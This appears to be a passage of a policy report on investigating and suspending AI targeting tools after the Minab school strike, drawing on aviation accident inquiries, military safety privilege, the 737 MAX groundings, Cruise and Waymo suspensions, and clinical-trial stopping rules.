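| Notion | The tool was a cause if | Evidence that would settle it |
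|---|---|---|
| Tool error | The software produced a false output from data that were good enough to produce a true one | The inputs and output for the site, and a re-run |
| But-for cause | The deaths would not have happened without the tool | The targets and timetable the force would have had without it |
| Lost check | Use of the tool removed or weakened a check that could have caught the error | Procedures and checking times with and without the tool |

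The Minab school strike was probably not caused by a tool error. If Maven recommended the site because the database listed a naval facility there, the recommendation was wrong because the data was wrong. Maven's logs could overturn this conclusion if, for example, they showed that the system had recent images of a walled-off school and still classed the building as part of the base.

To judge whether Maven was a but-for cause, reviewers have to imagine the same day without it. US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose they could have prepared only 300 without it. If the compound ranked 40th among the targets, they would have hit it anyway. If it ranked 700th, they would have hit it later or not at all. Even a short delay might have saved the children, because schools are likely to close once a war has begun.

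The limited public information suggests that the site ranked high as a target. Shalev places the strike in the first hour of the assault, and intelligence about a senior commander would have moved the site up any target list. The deaths would therefore probably have happened without Maven, unless Maven itself gave the site its high rank.

The but-for notion is also very broad. The deaths would not have happened without the missiles or the ships that carried them either. Reviewers who used this notion alone would list almost everything that worked as planned as a cause.

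A lost check is the most plausible of the three, but it is hard to prove. Reviewers would have to show that someone would have made the check without the tool, that the tool was the reason they did not, and that the check had a real chance of finding the school. There is good evidence for the last point, because an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and the school was in public listings.

The evidence that Maven was the reason is much weaker. Commanders who bypassed warnings for speed might have done the same with paper files. But software that produces targets faster than people can check them creates pressure to skip checks. Checking 1,000 targets for two hours each takes 2,000 hours of work. A staff of 2,000, like the one the XVIII Airborne Corps compared itself with, could finish in a morning, while a team of 20 would need ten days of ten hours each. Jack Shanahan, the founding director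 of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's article about the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review", although he was talking about the future.

Reviewers could estimate the probability that a check the tool replaced would have stopped the strike. Suppose a manual check would have found the school 60% of the time, and a quick look at Maven's screen would have found it 10% of the time. Replacing the manual check with the quick look raises the chance that the strike goes ahead from 40% to 90%. If the manual check would catch everything the quick look catches, the chance that it would have stopped a strike that went ahead is (90 − 40) / 90, or about 56%. A tool can therefore have more than doubled the risk even though nobody can be sure that the strike would have been stopped without it. Reviewers could estimate the two detection rates by giving analysts old target files with known errors,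 some with the tool and some without it.

The remedy depends on whether the cause was a tool error or a lost check. Developers may be able to correct a tool error by changing the model, but they cannot restore a lost check that way. The force would have to reinstate the check and accept striking fewer targets.

### The Pentagon's inquiry

The Pentagon ordered an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, the type it used after the 2021 Kabul drone strike. A general from outside the chain of command is leading it, and an unnamed official told NPR that the investigation would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened", as Lawfare reports. The Pentagon has not named the general.

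According to Cohen, members of Congress have said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Cooper and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. President Trump said in July that he did not think "there can be a conclusive report".

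In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

By early July, the military had also not ordered the third and final stage of battle damage assessment, a review it would normally carry out. Analysts completed the first two stages within a week of the strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened.

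A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not take place at the same time, but another CNN source said they could have. The second account is more persuasive, because the agency's review would not have decided who was at fault and the investigators could have used it as evidence. The second source also suggested a different motive. In 2025 a third-stage assessment had undermined Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

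The delay mattered for military operations as well as public accountability. CNN's sources said that Central Command had shared what investigators learned in interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. Most of the campaign's 13,000 targets had not yet been struck when the first two stages of damage assessment ended. If other entries in the target database were as old as the one for Minab, an early warning to the people using it could have saved lives. The ICRC recommends "timely" reviews, and even a thorough report does not meet that standard if it stays with one command for months.

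### The UN fact-finding mission

The UN Human Rights Council created the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022. In a report dated 14 September 2026, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective was more than negligence, because US forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission also called for full compensation for victims and independent investigation of alleged violations by all parties, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

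"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. It therefore probably had no access to Maven's logs or to the record of who approved the strike. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The hardest element to establish from outside is that US forces were aware of the risk. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings, if accurate, is strong evidence that they were.

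A finding that people were reckless does not rule out problems with the tool. The article on Völkerrechtsblog argues that a force that uses an AI-DSS in targeting must, as part of its duty to verify targets, take measures to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. On this view, relying on Maven's recommendation without checking the age of the underlying data would be a failure of precaution, even if the software had worked as its developers intended.

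### What Central Command changed

The Yeshiva World reported in September that Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The Decoder describes one possible such check, in which software would automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person.

That comparison would probably have flagged the school. It would also be more useful than a general warning about old data, which commanders may have seen on nearly every target in Iran. An alert that public maps show a primary school at the aim point gives commanders a specific reason to stop. But commanders who bypassed one kind of warning could bypass this one too, and public maps will not show that a house has filled with displaced families since the war began.

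Shanahan's criticism was mainly about people. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. A command short of targeting specialists will also have too few people who can judge whether an AI checker's alert is right.

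There is no public sign that Central Command suspended Maven or any other tool after the strike, even briefly. Nine days later, the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven permanent. One argument for keeping it in use was that, if the database was at fault, any replacement would have read the same false entry. Central Command could have kept using Maven but barred strikes on any target whose intelligence was more than, say, a year old until an analyst had looked at a recent image. It is not publicly known whether the tightened procedures include such a rule.

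## Who investigates, and how people are protected when they report errors

US Central Command carried out the Minab strike and, according to members of Congress, then withheld the report on it. In civil aviation, an outside authority investigates crashes, so an airline cannot withhold the report on its own. The authority investigates to prevent further accidents rather than to punish anyone. Armed forces already use a version of this method for their own accidents. Extending it to AI-assisted strikes would probably uncover errors that now stay hidden, but aviation has some advantages that a force at war lacks.

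### How civil aviation investigates accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for accident investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains them. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the country where the accident happened runs the inquiry. The airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. A country that lost many of its citizens may send an expert to visit the site. Investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within 12 months. They do not assign blame, and ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires anyone who wants to do so to use separate proceedings.

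Flight recorders provide evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory, as the Aegis recording did after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Independent investigators can find fault with the airline, the manufacturer or the regulator because they work for none of them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

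Confidential reporting covers errors that never cause a crash. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who misread an altitude can report the mistake to NASA, which removes the names, without having to admit it to the FAA, which issues pilots' licences.

NASA's system, which began in 1976, grew out of a plane crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

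It is harder to measure how many crashes such reports have prevented since. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) repeats the common view that shared incident databases deserve much of the credit for making commercial aviation safer over the decades. Aircraft, collision-warning systems and training also improved over that period, so how much the databases contributed is uncertain.

The rules also work imperfectly in practice. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has complained that only 48% of accidents since 2018 had led to a published final report, according to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. Some countries have ended investigations early or handed them to other organisations. In March 2026 ICAO responded with guidance on conflicts of interest, prompted by accidents that may have involved unlawful interference with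 the aircraft. A country with a conflict of interest may pass the inquiry to another state or invite outside observers. ICAO also clarified that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence. The changes apply from November 2028.

### Military safety investigations

After a serious accident, the US Air Force runs two inquiries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An accident investigation board takes months and publishes its report, which the service can use for discipline. A safety investigation board looks for the root cause and tries to share the lessons with the rest of the force as soon as possible.

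The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), last amended in 2019, sets the rules for all the services. Nobody may serve on both inquiries into the same accident. Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality when they investigate aviation accidents, friendly fire, or accidents with complex systems. They must make the promise explicitly, record it, and offer it only when they need it to get a frank account. The Pentagon may not use the statement to discipline anyone or decide who is liable, and may not release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court affirmed the protection from release in 1984, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*.

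The protection covers statements made under a promise of confidentiality and the safety investigators' own analysis, but not the underlying facts. Both the safety and legal inquiries can examine the wreckage, and raw flight-recorder data can generally be released. A legal investigator can also question the same witness again, because the promise covers only what the witness told the safety investigator. An analyst who approved a wrong target could therefore tell the safety inquiry that the team had stopped checking map dates to keep up, and still face discipline if the legal inquiry proved it from the logs.

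The military protection goes further than its civil counterpart in one respect. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the civil investigator, interviews a witness, relevant parts of the statement become public, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004). None of these documents measures how much more people disclose under a promise of confidentiality, but the services have defended the practice in court for decades, which suggests they find it useful.

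### The same error with different victims

Suppose an AI-DSS relies on an old map and recommends the wrong building, and four people die in the strike. If the four are American soldiers, the strike is friendly fire, and a Department of Defense instruction requires both a safety and a legal investigation. If the system contributed to the deaths, the office that manages it must analyse the hazards and recommend ways to reduce them, especially those that lead to human error. The services must also share the lessons with others that use similar equipment. Practice may fall short of these requirements, since the instruction still requires friendly-fire reports to go to Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon closed in 2011.

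If the four are flour workers, the definition of friendly fire does not cover them, because it includes allied troops, contractors and aid workers who accompany US forces, but not local civilians. Their deaths go to a civilian harm assessment, and the minimum record for that assessment does not include the name of the software. They may also go to an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, and commanders can use its findings for discipline.

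The Pentagon could probably narrow this gap without a new law. Its general definition of an accident includes unplanned events in which military activities injure outsiders and, read literally, this covers the flour workers. The obstacle is a screening question about whether the outcome was intended. A force might answer that it meant to destroy the building. The secretary of a military department can also authorise promises of confidentiality for other kinds of accident.

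### The argument for protecting people who report errors

Analysts know much that logs don't record, such as why they skipped a check, which warnings everyone ignores and how often the tool has nearly caused a disaster. They will disclose less if doing so could end their careers. Punishing one analyst also does little to fix faulty software that thousands of others use. If a separate inquiry can still establish guilt from other evidence, promising analysts confidentiality does little to weaken accountability and may save lives.

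The argument is stronger for AI than for most equipment because the software is shared. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) imagines drones that mistake civilians for targets because of a pattern in the local clothing. Each platoon commander sees one error and takes it for an accident, so the drones stay in use for a month. Sharing reports between platoons and with their superiors would have revealed the pattern sooner.

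Pooling cases across units and reporting more errors can make a pattern much easier to detect. Suppose an error affects one in 500 recommendations, and nobody suspects a pattern until they have seen two cases. A unit that handles 200 recommendations has about a 6% chance of seeing two or more cases. Ten such units that pool their cases have a 91% chance. If people report only a quarter of the errors, the pooled chance falls to 26%.

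Near misses matter because they are usually more common than disasters, and reviewers can count them before anyone dies. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating them as data about the health of the whole deployment, making them easy to report, and protecting people who report them. Air traffic control organisations already log errors by their AI systems even when no safety incident follows, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

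Reports create legal risks for the commanders who receive them. On Kwik's analysis, commanders who did not know of a fault cannot have had criminal intent, but once they know, they cannot reasonably keep using the tool as before. This is good for civilians, but it gives commanders a reason to discourage reports. Reports should therefore go outside the chain of command, just as pilots report to NASA rather than the FAA.

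### Where war differs from aviation

Military forces have some selfish reasons to learn from errors, such as not wasting missiles on flour stores, but these are weaker than the reasons in aviation. Aircrew usually share their passengers' fate and an airline that crashes its aircraft loses customers, whereas an analyst in an operations centre is in no danger from a wrong recommendation and the force does not depend on the flour workers' families for business. The victims also cannot use an internal reporting channel. Annex 13 protects outsiders partly by having the country where the accident happened lead the investigation, which would have put Iran in charge in the Minab case. A more realistic rule would let relatives and charities submit evidence and require the force to tell them the result.

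A second difference is that a military inquiry may uncover war crimes. The Geneva Conventions require states to prosecute the gravest of these, so a confidential inquiry cannot grant amnesty for them. Even in aviation, the American rule that protects pilots' reports to NASA excludes accidents and criminal offences. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each attack in which AI helps to choose the target or recommend lethal force. This is compatible with protected reporting if different people run the confidential inquiry and the inquiry into who is accountable.

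Like civilian harm assessors, safety investigators must stop if they discover a crime that contributed to the deaths. Under Department of Defense rules, the official who ordered the safety inquiry then decides whether it continues. After an AI-assisted strike, the inquiry should normally continue, because the tool may still be nominating targets while prosecutors spend years on the case. Although the two inquiries are separate, a judge in a criminal trial can order the release of limited parts of a protected statement if a fair trial requires it, and investigators should tell witnesses this.

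Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a military cannot safely publish its tool's weaknesses the way aviation investigators publish their findings for every airline to learn from. But much of what the public wants to know is less sensitive. Iran, for example, already knows where the school was and who died in it. A report could confirm those facts, explain whether software contributed, and describe the remedy without revealing how well the model detects launchers. Details of a weakness could be published once engineers have fixed it.

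The Pentagon's existing secrecy rules would not achieve this. They allow officials to release a protected safety report once they have removed anything that identifies the accident, but some accidents are too well known to disguise. In those cases, the findings can generally be released only after 30 years, so the lessons of the best-known strikes would stay secret longest. If a force copied the confidential inquiry but not the public one, the families of people killed in a strike would be told less than an airman's family is told after an accident.

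The biggest weakness is that one command may be responsible for the tool, the strike and the review. The military rules separate the legal and safety investigations from each other but not from the command. In friendly-fire cases, the combatant commander convenes the legal investigation and endorses the safety report before it goes to the service's safety centre. Even an urgent warning to other units needs the commander's endorsement. The rules call for a disinterested investigator only "whenever possible".

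A stronger arrangement already exists for collisions between military and civil aircraft. The NTSB's investigation takes priority and has first claim on the evidence. Military members may take part in it, but not in determining the probable cause. Congress could give the same rights to a team of outsiders with security clearances when an AI-assisted strike kills civilians.

### Possible reviewers

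| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | Immediate, including to the people involved | Knows the operation, rarely the model | None |
| Higher command | High, and can compare units | Operations, intelligence and law | Low if it ordered the strike |
| Military test office | Good if the command hands over its logs | Strong on measuring performance | Moderate, but lower if it had passed the tool |
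| Inspector general | Broad, including to internal records | Strong on procedure, needs technical help | Fairly high, though inside the same department |
| Legislature | Can demand briefings, but may wait months | Low without specialist staff | High from the military, low from party politics |
| Vendor | Knows the model, may not see the operation | Strong on the software | Low, since it wants to keep the contract |
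| International body | Usually none to logs or operators | Strong on law and witness evidence | High |

These ratings are rough, but no reviewer does well in all three columns. The unit should still review first, because it can warn others the same day. For a strike that killed civilians, an inspector general could lead, with engineers from the test office re-running the software. The technical help is essential because, according to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026), AI systems can go wrong at many moments, such as a data update or a retraining, and the cause is hard to work out from the system's behaviour.

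Vendors would have to answer questions but should not write the findings. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, companies that are well placed to document such failures rarely share them because a record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. The Pentagon can give contractors access to protected safety information if they sign a nondisclosure agreement, but those outside the investigation never see the confidential witness statements.

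Legislators have less access to protected safety reports than their powers suggest. Under a 1989 agreement, the chair and the senior minority member of each armed services committee can ask for a briefing on a report and read the relevant parts there, but they may not share the protected contents with colleagues or staff. They can therefore find out whether a command has ignored a warning, but they cannot hold a hearing about it. The UN mission on Iran, by contrast, could publish its conclusions about Minab, but the US government did not answer its letters.

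### Proposals for sharing military AI incidents

A House subcommittee's draft for the 2027 US defence bill comes closest to the aviation model. The draft would create a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Incidents would include events in which an AI system "could foreseeably cause unintended harm", so near misses would count. Members of the armed forces, civilian staff and contractors could make protected disclosures, and the programme would circulate the lessons.

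Wiley warns that contractors may find the protection weak. The draft protects people who report in good faith only from adverse contract action based on the report alone. This limit is reasonable, since a vendor could otherwise report a known defect and keep its contract whatever an audit found. A more serious weakness is that the defence secretary would appoint the official in charge, so the programme would lack the independence that NASA has from the FAA.

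The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026, deals better with record-keeping than with error reporting. It would require the Pentagon to have logs good enough for investigations and after-action reviews before using AI to recommend lethal targets. But its list of "covered incidents" concentrates on stolen models, tampering, foreign spying and dangerous model behaviour. Bombing a flour store because of an outdated map would not clearly qualify, although the defence secretary could add such errors to the list. The bill was at an early stage in June 2026.

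*Incident reporting*, an undated proposal, would have governments report serious AI incidents within 48 hours, so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack. This could help if a drone strayed across a border in peacetime, but two states already at war would have little reason to believe each other's reports.

Wider agreement looks distant. Only about 35 countries endorsed the final document of a recent summit on military AI, and neither the United States nor China did, according to UDLAP's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. UN General Assembly resolution 80/58, which does not bind states, affirms that international law applies to military AI from design to decommissioning. Arguello (2026) argues that this supports making incident response part of governance. Sharing among allies is more likely. The US services can already agree to exchange protected accident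 findings with partners that use similar systems, if those partners keep the findings confidential and share their own.

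## How aviation, road transport and medicine decide to stop using a system

Investigators can take a year or more to explain an accident. Until they finish, someone has to decide whether to keep using the system that may have caused it. Aviation and road regulators have had to make this decision under pressure, while medical researchers settle much of it before a trial begins.

### The 737 MAX after the first crash

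On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. Flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. Most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had removed it from their manual with the FAA's approval. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the crash, according to The Columbian's summary of a later inspector general's report.

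On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews to use an existing procedure if the aircraft kept pitching down by itself. The directive did not mention MCAS, on the grounds that an unfamiliar name might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, objected that the cues in an MCAS failure differed from those the procedure was meant for, so pilots would take longer to diagnose the problem.

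In December the FAA estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The agency expected a correction by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

That decision looks less reckless when the risk is calculated for those months alone. Fifteen crashes in 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. If an average of 400 aircraft flew for the eight months until July, they would fly about 267 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash in that time would be about 3%.

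But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash over the same eight months would be about 24%. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, when FAA guidance allows four, and had called the result "catastrophic". The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. The FAA was relying on pilots to respond properly at a rate that nobody had measured. An armed force does the same if it assumes that its analysts will reject a tool's wrong targets.

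Stephen Dickson, who later became the FAA's administrator, testified that the agency had not known the root cause of the crash. But in written answers he said that by the time of the November directive, the FAA had decided that Boeing must change the design to address MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, gave a better explanation when he told committee staff that pilots are "part of the system". The FAA understood the fault well enough to want a redesign, but trusted pilots to cope until it was ready. In February 2019 its officials told the committee's leaders that the crash was a "one-off".

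### The second crash and the groundings

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The airline stopped flying its four other 737 MAXs. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft over the next three days (Associated Press, *Which countries have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX jets*, 2019). The table shows some of the main decisions.

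| Date | Regulator | What it stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Flights by its airlines' 96 aircraft | Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off |
| 12 March | European Union | All flights in its airspace | A similar cause "cannot be excluded" |
| 13 March | Canada | All flights into, out of and over the country | Satellite data showed a similar flight profile |
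| 13 March | United States | All flights by its airlines or in its territory | Wreckage and better satellite data pointed to a possible shared cause |

China's early grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 challenged American authority over world aviation, according to The Washington Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge*. On 12 March, Singapore went further by banning the aircraft whichever airline flew it (Fortune, 2019). Canada acted on satellite data that Fortune called "new but inconclusive".

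In a notice of 11 March, the FAA acknowledged the reported similarities but said the investigation had just begun. The next evening it still saw "no basis to order grounding". On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials the two flight paths laid over each other and told them about a part from the wreckage that showed the wing flaps had been up. MCAS operates only with the flaps up. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

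Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the Boeing 737 MAX sooner because the two crashes looked alike. One made a preliminary estimate of a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to NBC San Diego's report on the inspector general's findings. The engineer never finished the analysis because detailed flight data were lacking, and senior officials chose to wait for the data. Those officials were frustrated that foreign regulators had not waited too, Shepardson reports. The inspector general concluded that the wait followed the agency's usual processes but called them "outdated", according to CNN (2023).

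A second crash so soon was itself evidence that the December estimate was badly wrong. If the estimate had been right, the chance of another MCAS crash by 10 March would have been only about 1%. Even before anyone had examined the wreckage, a bad estimate was a more likely explanation than such an improbable event. There is still a reasonable argument for waiting, because accidents that look alike can have different causes, and a regulator that grounded aircraft after every resemblance would sometimes strand passengers unnecessarily. However, a regulator can lift a mistaken grounding within days.

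The FAA eventually grounded the aircraft before the cause was proven. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), its order, cites only the "possibility of a shared cause". The disagreement in March was therefore about how strong the evidence had to be that the crashes were similar. At the engineer's estimated rate, three more days of flying carried about a 1.4% risk of another crash, even with the whole world fleet still flying. The December decision was more dangerous, because it exposed passengers for months and relied on an untested assumption about pilots.

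### How the aircraft returned

The grounding order allowed test flights and flights without passengers to move aircraft into storage. The FAA lifted it on 18 November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to override it. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots, changes to some wiring, and a test flight for each aircraft before it carried passengers again. According to HSToday, the agency often delegates checks of design changes to Boeing but did these itself. European regulators lifted their own ban in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the aircraft in January 2023.

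The grounding also gave engineers time to find other problems. In January 2020 the flight computers on a test aircraft failed to start properly after an update, although the same software had worked in simulators. In April Boeing identified a fault unrelated to MCAS that could also move the tail surfaces without a command from the pilots. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT, an Australian radio station.

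A later grounding was much shorter. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 over Portland, Oregon, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours, although nobody had died. Mechanics inspected each aircraft and returned the sound ones to service within weeks. Inspecting each aircraft would not have worked for MCAS, because they all had the same software. An AI-DSS presents the same problem, since a unit's copy may have made no serious mistakes only because it has not met the conditions that cause them.

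### Cruise and the missing part of the video

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

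California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

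A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The firm did not find that the employees had intended to deceive the DMV, though in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

One collision is weak evidence of how often a fleet of cars will hurt people, so the suspension would be harder to defend on the collision alone. Cruise's incomplete disclosure strengthened the case because the DMV also depended on the company for information about its other crashes. If a company leaves out the worst part of one accident, regulators have less reason to trust its favourable reports on the rest. The same reasoning applies to Boeing's simulator test and to a military command that keeps a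 tool's logs from reviewers.

The DMV still let Cruise test cars with a safety driver inside. Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide. It later cut about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. General Motors cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was probably only part of the reason.

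### Waymo and the freeway restriction

The DMV chose a narrower measure for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any California freeway, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

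Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV nevertheless found an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working and similar incidents had occurred in May. The repeated near misses mattered more than any single event. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company had already halted freeway rides once earlier in the year. Any changes it made after that pause had evidently not solved the problem.

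Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. The freeway restriction is easy to enforce, since the car's software can detect when it is on a freeway and the police can see it there. It matches the fault less closely, because city streets have construction zones too, though a mistake at lower speed is less likely to kill a worker. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. The California restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

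### Stopping rules in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to a new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. If the treatment is killing patients, the trial should stop early. But the company paying for the trial has reason to be optimistic, and doctors who knew the interim results might treat patients differently. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, which sees the results for each group while the company and the doctors do not. The committee recommends whether to continue, and the company normally decides. Regulators can also halt a trial.

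Checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Researchers often treat a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a treatment has no effect, a committee that applies this threshold once has a 5% chance of a false alarm, while one that applies it five times as the data accumulate has about a 14% chance of at least one.

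Statisticians solve this by making the threshold stricter. Stuart Pocock proposed the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. Let *z* be the observed difference divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the trial crosses the threshold at look *k* of *K* if *z* is at least *C*√(*K*/*k*) in either direction, where *C* is about 2.04 for five looks. The table gives the corresponding probabilities.

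| Look | Ordinary 5% threshold | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Chance of any false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The choice between the two rules depends on what the committee fears more. The O'Brien and Fleming rule protects against stopping a trial early because of promising results in a few patients, but it would also let an early sign of harm pass. Many trials therefore require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit.

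The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the committee has to look at the right outcome. Doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent deaths. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving those two drugs in 1989 and continued with a third. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, so anyone monitoring only heart traces would have thought they worked. A force that judges a targeting tool by how many buildings it finds could make the same mistake.

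Statistical rules also leave room for judgement. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused trials of its COVID-19 vaccine after one participant became seriously ill with neurological symptoms. One case could not cross a statistical threshold, but it was enough to justify stopping doses until experts had reviewed it. British regulators let the British trial resume within a week, while the American trial remained on hold for almost seven weeks.

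### Who could stop use, and at what cost

| Case | Who could stop it | Evidence | What stopped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Each country's regulator, or any airline | Two similar crashes | All passenger flights | Over $20 billion for Boeing |
| Cruise | The DMV or the company | One serious injury and an incomplete account of it | Driverless cars, but not cars with a safety driver | A halted business and lost jobs |
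| Waymo | The DMV or the company | Repeated near misses | Freeway driving | Lost freeway rides |
| Clinical trial | The company on the committee's advice, or a regulator | Worse outcomes than in the comparison group | The trial or one treatment | Less knowledge, and delay if the treatment works |

The DMV acted against Waymo after less harm than it did against Cruise, which makes sense because the restriction on Waymo was less disruptive. A regulator that can only ban a system completely will tend to wait for stronger evidence, and people may be hurt while it waits.

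### Where the comparison with war breaks down

No outside regulator can make a military stop using a targeting tool. When the FAA hesitated to ground the 737 MAX, China and the European Union could ground it without the FAA's permission, but foreign governments had no such power over Maven after the Minab strike. Allies have a little more influence, because they can refuse to act on targets that another country's software has nominated.

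An enemy can also exploit a stopping rule. If it knew that a certain error rate would suspend a tool, it could plant decoys until the tool reached that rate. Waymo does not face this risk from road workers, who do not put out cones to get its cars banned from the freeway. A military force would have to show its exact thresholds to reviewers while keeping them secret from the enemy. It might also have to conceal any suspension, because an enemy that learned of one would know when the force was slower.

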